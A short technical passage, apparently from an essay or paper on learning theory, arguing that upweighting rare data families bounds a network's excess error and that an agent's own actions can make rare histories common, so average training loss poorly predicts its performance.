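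Adding training data from a rare family of sources reduces the problem. If designers give the family a fraction λ of the training data, the network's average excess error on it is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. With η = 0.01 and λ = 1%, η/λ is 1 instead of 10,000. Designers can do this only for families they think of in advance.

This weakness is more serious for an agent, because an agent influences which histories occur. A beginning that appears once in a million training sequences may appear every time if the agent's actions lead to it. The average log loss from training is then almost no guide to how well the agent predicts in the situations it creates.
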